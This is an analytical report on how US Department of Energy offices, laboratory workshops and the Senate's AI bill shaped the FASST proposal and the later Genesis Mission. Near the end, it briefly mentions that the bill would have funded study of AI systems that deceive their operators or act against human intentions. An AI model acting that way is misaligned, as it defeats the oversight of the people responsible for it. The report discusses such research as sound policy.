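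The department can sometimes get its contractors to comply when it demands it. In March 2022 the Inspector General asked ten contractors at five sites for payroll records to search for fraud. The contractors indicated they would refuse, and for more than a year the department did not make them comply. The Inspector General took the matter to the Secretary in May 2023. On 5 October the department asked one contractor to provide the data within 30 days, and that contractor delivered it on 3 November. By mid-November the department had made the same demand of seven others, and the NNSA was preparing to instruct the last two.

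This account comes from one party to the dispute and concerns payroll data rather than research. Still, it shows that the department can exert central authority by invoking its contract with each operator. Most of the delay came from headquarters' reluctance to do so. If a watchdog with legal powers had to wait 19 months for the first of this data, AITO had little chance of forcing a laboratory to report its AI projects without the Secretary's active support.

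The department can also coordinate research when the offices with money take part. For 2021 it requested $213.6 million for the Energy Storage Grand Challenge, a joint programme that five offices would fund from their own budgets. In a shared budget table, each office commits to a visible sum, though this doesn't prove that the offices planned their research together. AITO's budget chapter lists only AITO's own running costs, with no commitments from other offices.

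Decentralisation probably explains why coordination was hard, while AITO's small budget and limited powers explain why it could do little about it. The published evidence doesn't show which mattered more. The most helpful further evidence would be records of what AITO asked for and how other offices replied. If senior officials rejected the reporting directive because they didn't want to impose it on the laboratories, then AITO lacked their support. If they approved it and the laboratories ignored it, the problem was the department's weak control over its laboratories.

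Reporting rates for each laboratory would help too. If the laboratories reported few of their projects before reporting became compulsory and most of them afterwards, that would suggest that AITO mainly needed more authority. If reporting stayed patchy under a firm rule, or if offices reported everything and still refused to merge duplicate projects, the power to compel reporting would not have solved the problem. Testing whether AITO mainly needed more money would require a central office with research funds to offer. AIQ could be that office if Congress funds it, although it would have hundreds of times AITO's budget and the backing of a presidential programme.

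## How far it shaped FASST and the Genesis Mission

The coordinating offices deserve some credit for the department's large AI programme. AITO took part in department-wide discussions of AI research in 2021 and 2022, and CET ran the public consultation on FASST in 2024. But the national laboratories and the Office of Science were planning such a programme before Perry founded AITO, and the dates, authors and budgets suggest that they did most to shape it. The link from FASST to the Genesis Mission is less certain. The two programmes are similar, but the order that launched Genesis doesn't mention FASST.

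### The laboratories' plan

From July to October 2019 the Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories held four large meetings on using AI in science. The series began before Perry announced AITO in September. Jeffrey Nichols of Oak Ridge chaired the meetings with Rick Stevens of Argonne and Katherine Yelick of Berkeley. Similar meetings in 2007 had led to the department's exascale programme, and the laboratories hoped to repeat that success. *AI for Science Town Halls* (Nichols 2019), a set of slides for the department's computing advisers, described a search for "the next big thing, complementing exascale".

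The chairs, Stevens, Nichols and Yelick, published their report, *AI for Science*, in 2020. Its 16 chapters cover subjects from fusion to electricity infrastructure. The department's contact for it was Barbara Helland, who led computing research at the Office of Science. She also closed the final meeting in Washington, according to the programme from ORAU, a university consortium that works for the department.

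The Office of Science then asked the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC) to assess the opportunity and suggest a strategy. According to the committee's September 2020 report, ASCAC (2020), over 1,300 scientists attended the 2019 meetings, from all 17 laboratories, 39 companies and more than 90 universities. The report recommended a ten-year "AI for Science" initiative with as much money as the exascale programme. The work would cover applications, algorithms, software and new hardware, starting with research and moving on to development and deployment. A presidential advisory council had already recommended something similar.

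By September 2020, then, the laboratories had a subject, a timetable and a rough price. AITO was still counting the department's AI projects.

### AITO and the roundtables

AITO's best-documented contribution was to the AI@DOE roundtables, held from December 2021 to February 2022 to identify the Department of Energy's AI research priorities for the next decade. According to the catalogue record of the department's *AI@DOE Interim Executive Report* (2022), the report was for the Office of Science, the NNSA and the applied energy offices, "in collaboration with" AITO. Its four authors came from four laboratories. One challenge it lists is using AI to support high-consequence decisions while managing risk, which was close to AITO's work at the time.

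The laboratories held another round of workshops in the summer of 2022. *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023) combined the results into a plan for a "major and transformational initiative". Carter, Feddema and colleagues, who wrote it, credited the Office of Science and the NNSA with guiding the workshops. The programme committee, which included Stevens, had one member from each of six laboratories. The executive summary lists the AI@DOE report among its references but does not mention AITO.

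AITO may still have helped to widen a science programme into one for the whole department. ASCAC had addressed its 2020 proposal to the Office of Science, while the 2023 plan covered science, energy and national security together, as FASST later did. The roundtables, held between the proposal and the plan, brought in the NNSA and the applied energy offices. The four people who wrote the AI@DOE report also contributed to the 2023 plan. However, the 2019 meetings had already drawn people from every laboratory and covered energy and manufacturing, so the scope might have widened without AITO.

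The case for a much larger programme rested on changes in AI. Carter and colleagues recalled that in 2019 research groups had seemed able to make large gains by adopting AI on their own. By 2023, large language models had shown abilities that appeared only at great scale, and few groups could afford to train one. The 2023 plan called for several coordinated campaigns, each with hundreds of people and comparable in scale to the exascale project.

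### FASST and the laboratories' case for frontier AI

CET cannot have originated FASST, because FASST already had its name before CET existed. On 20 September 2023, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy group, sent the Senate energy committee a statement titled *Recent Advances in Artificial Intelligence and the Department of Energy's Role* (Kaushik 2023). It supported an office for critical and emerging technology and, as a separate proposal, FASST, a "multi-billion-dollar annual program". Biden's AI order came almost six weeks later, and CET opened in December.

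The department formally announced FASST in May 2024 and published a roadmap on 16 July. *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), from the American Institute of Physics, identified Stevens as one of FASST's architects. By then he had co-chaired the 2019 meetings, helped lead the 2023 plan and presented FASST to ASCAC, which makes him the clearest personal link between the three.

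FASST had four parts, set out in the Department of Energy's *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), a set of CET slides:

- **Data:** turn the department's classified and unclassified scientific data into a form suitable for training AI.
- **Computing:** build energy-efficient supercomputers for AI, with faster networks and more storage.
- **Models:** train and test "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI models for science, at the same scale as the largest commercial models.
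- **Applications:** adapt those models to problems in science, energy and national security.

The parts were meant to work together. To find a battery that uses only abundant materials, for example, researchers would clean and label decades of measurements from the department's X-ray facilities. They would train a chemistry model on these data using a laboratory supercomputer, then use the model to propose new materials. A robotic laboratory would make and test the most promising ones, and researchers would add the results, including failures, to the training data.

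FASST's four parts only partly match ASCAC's four themes of 2020. Data became a separate part, and large trained models replaced algorithms and software. FASST looks like the laboratories' earlier plan, revised after ChatGPT's release.

The laboratories argued that they were well placed to build frontier AI (the most capable models of the time) for problems that companies would neglect. Stevens told ASCAC that companies were interested in scientific models but couldn't afford to train them on the enormous amounts of data the department produces. The laboratories also had the computers. Carter and colleagues estimated that by late 2023 the department's Frontier and Aurora machines would together have nearly five times the capacity of the system OpenAI used for GPT-4.

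This advantage was limited because other scientists were already using the machines. Stevens thought that FASST could "completely consume" both of the Office of Science's exascale computers, so the department would have to build more. He sketched 11 possible models, each needing about 100 people, and estimated that the department would have to add around 2,000 staff in all. The laboratories had the data and a good start in computing but not yet the money or staff, and Carter and colleagues had warned that AI researchers were leaving for industry.

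### The bill that would have paid for it

Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the Department of Energy AI Act on 10 July 2024. The bill would have authorised both FASST and an office of critical and emerging technology, according to Axios' *Manchin's new AI research bill* (2024). The original text of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) allowed $12 billion over five years, or $2.4 billion a year. By comparison, the department had requested $455 million for all its AI projects in 2025. At least eight AI centres at national laboratories would each have received $30 million or more a year.

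The bill is good evidence that Congress was working from the laboratories' ideas rather than AITO's. It required FASST's strategic plan to be consistent with the laboratories' 2023 plan and a 2024 laboratory report, *AI for Energy*, but did not mention AITO's strategy for 2022 to 2025. A separate section would have given CET a permanent legal basis and the task of assessing American competitiveness in new technologies, but the bill made the Secretary responsible for FASST.

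The Senate energy committee approved an amended version, which Manchin reported on 21 November 2024. It kept the programme and the laboratory centres but removed the $2.4 billion and the minimum sum for each centre. Congress never passed the bill, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as defunct in its entry *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). AGORA also lists a smaller bill from September 2024 that would have provided $300 million a year. That bill failed too, so FASST remained a proposal.

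### What CET contributed

The strongest evidence of CET's influence is its work under Biden's October 2023 order on AI. CET's slides list the department's tasks, which included opening testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems), checking models for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and training new AI researchers. The department was also supporting a national pilot to give researchers access to computing. Other offices did some of the work under the order. For instance, the department's cybersecurity and emergency response office published the assessment of AI's risks to energy infrastructure.

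This work was relevant to FASST, especially to the part on trustworthy models, because a department that already tested other organisations' models for dangerous abilities could more credibly offer to build its own. Stevens thought Biden's order had given the department a mandate to pursue FASST's aims, though only within its existing budget. The White House deserves more credit for that mandate than CET, which the order created.

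CET also ran the public consultation. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024) asked how the department could use the laboratories' assets and work with outside partners. CET opened it on 12 September 2024, two months after FASST's four parts became public, and closed it on 11 November, six days after the presidential election. The responses came too late to influence FASST's basic design, and the outgoing administration had ten weeks left to act on them.

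Several outside commentators focused on governance. In an online note, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood called it the most compelling of FASST's promised outcomes, but he questioned what "AI-ready" data meant and pointed out that FASST had no funding and so no schedule. In Utility Dive, an energy trade publication, the consultant Paul DeCotis argued that the use of AI needed a sound governance and compliance structure. Kaushik supported FASST but warned that a model trained on classified data could give an adversary a single target from which to extract secrets. CET's experience was greatest in governance, so that was probably the part of FASST to which it could add most.

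### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Secretary of Energy to carry out the programme within the department. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates other agencies. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* that Gil is the mission's director. The order does not mention OSTR, CET's successor. It comes closest to giving the coordinating office a role by having the council of federal chief AI officers support Kratsios, but OSTR's director is only the department's deputy chief AI officer.

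The mission's main product is the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents, which can plan and carry out steps such as designing an experiment, running it and choosing the next one. The order gave the Secretary 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges. Within 270 days, by late August 2026, the department was to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. In September the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the programme's main web page, still said the mission "is building" the platform.

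The order provided no money, but funding followed in 2026:

| Date | Funding or commitment |
|---|---|
| March | The department invites bids for $293 million |
| July | The department selects 278 projects |
| July | Partners commit more than $800 million |
| October | The department awards $159 million to 12 larger projects |

The March figure comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026). The largest award announced in July was $60 million over three years for a project, led by Idaho National Laboratory, that aims to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) also reported a White House figure of $5 billion in federal commitments. The partners' $800 million includes computing credits, cloud services and access to AI models, according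 to the Department of Energy (2026).

It isn't clear how much of the federal money is new. The House Science Committee called the AIQ request a reallocation, but Zhang reported in November 2026 that Gil had disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. The award announcements don't resolve this, because a programme could announce the same awards whether it added to the laboratories' research budget or relabelled part of it.

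By October the department had selected 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). AIP reported that Gil told the House Science Committee the department had already built workflows in which supercomputers run experiments on their own and adjust them based on the results. But the department selected most of the projects in July or later, so it is too early to judge their scientific results, and certainly too early to judge whether the mission will achieve its stated aim of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade.

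### What Genesis took from FASST

Each part of FASST has a counterpart in Genesis:

| Part | FASST | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Prepare the department's own data for training AI | Connect data from the department, other agencies, universities and companies |
| Computing | Build new AI supercomputers | Link laboratory supercomputers with cloud computing |
| Models | Train large, trustworthy models for science | Train models for particular sciences and build AI agents |
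| Applications | Science, energy and national security | At least 20 national challenges in similar fields |

The programmes also differ in who does the work. The Senate bill would have put every FASST centre at a national laboratory. Under Genesis, laboratories lead 87 of the first 278 projects, according to the department's announcement, reprinted by The Quantum Insider as *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead at least half of the 12 larger projects chosen in October. Companies also have a bigger part in Genesis. In 2024 Stevens wanted the laboratories to build models that industry would not, whereas Genesis also relies on industry for models and computing.

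Lockwood's note describes FASST as "replaced by Genesis", which is fair but doesn't establish that Genesis grew out of FASST. McKenzie instead connected Genesis to the Trump administration's AI action plan, which had called for better scientific datasets. Almost any AI programme at the laboratories would use their data, supercomputers and experimental facilities, so the similarities in the table would probably exist even if nobody drafting the order had read the FASST roadmap.

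Some Genesis projects closely match the laboratories' 2023 plan, which proposed using AI to control particle accelerators and building digital twins (detailed computer models of real machines). In October 2026 the department funded a digital twin of a fusion device and a project led by Lawrence Berkeley to run accelerators autonomously. The laboratories had long been interested in both, and the researchers could have proposed them under any programme.

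FASST can therefore be traced back through the 2023 plan to the 2019 meetings, with a named person or a citation connecting each step. AITO appears in that history once, as a collaborator in the roundtables, and CET joined after FASST already had a name and a rough budget. The documented links do not extend to Genesis. Establishing that connection would require drafts of the order that used FASST documents, or evidence that the same staff worked on both. Such evidence may well exist, since many of the same people still work at the laboratories, but it would not necessarily involve the coordinating office.

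The two programmes differ most clearly on trustworthy AI. FASST included it in one of its four aims, and the Senate bill added a programme to study AI risks, including systems that deceive their operators or act against human intentions. The Genesis order instead requires cybersecurity, protection of classified data and vetting of users. It does not mention trustworthy AI or require any study of whether the models themselves might behave dangerously. The department's policy on generative AI doesn't make up for this, because it exempts most research.

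Gil may still care about part of the older aim. In a *Science* article published the day after the launch, he and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler argued that AI should produce verifiable results, with data and code open to public scrutiny. This would help other scientists catch a model's errors, though it is narrower than the risk programme in the Senate bill.

The laboratories had their own reasons to want trustworthy AI, so FASST's interest in it is not clear evidence of AITO's influence, even though AITO had published its risk playbook in 2022. ASCAC wrote in 2020 that scientific AI needed provable correctness and ways to expose bias and measure uncertainty, because a physicist can't use a prediction without knowing how far to trust it. AITO's mandate on trustworthy AI excluded research. AITO may have reinforced the idea through the roundtables, but little of any such influence reached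 the Genesis order.
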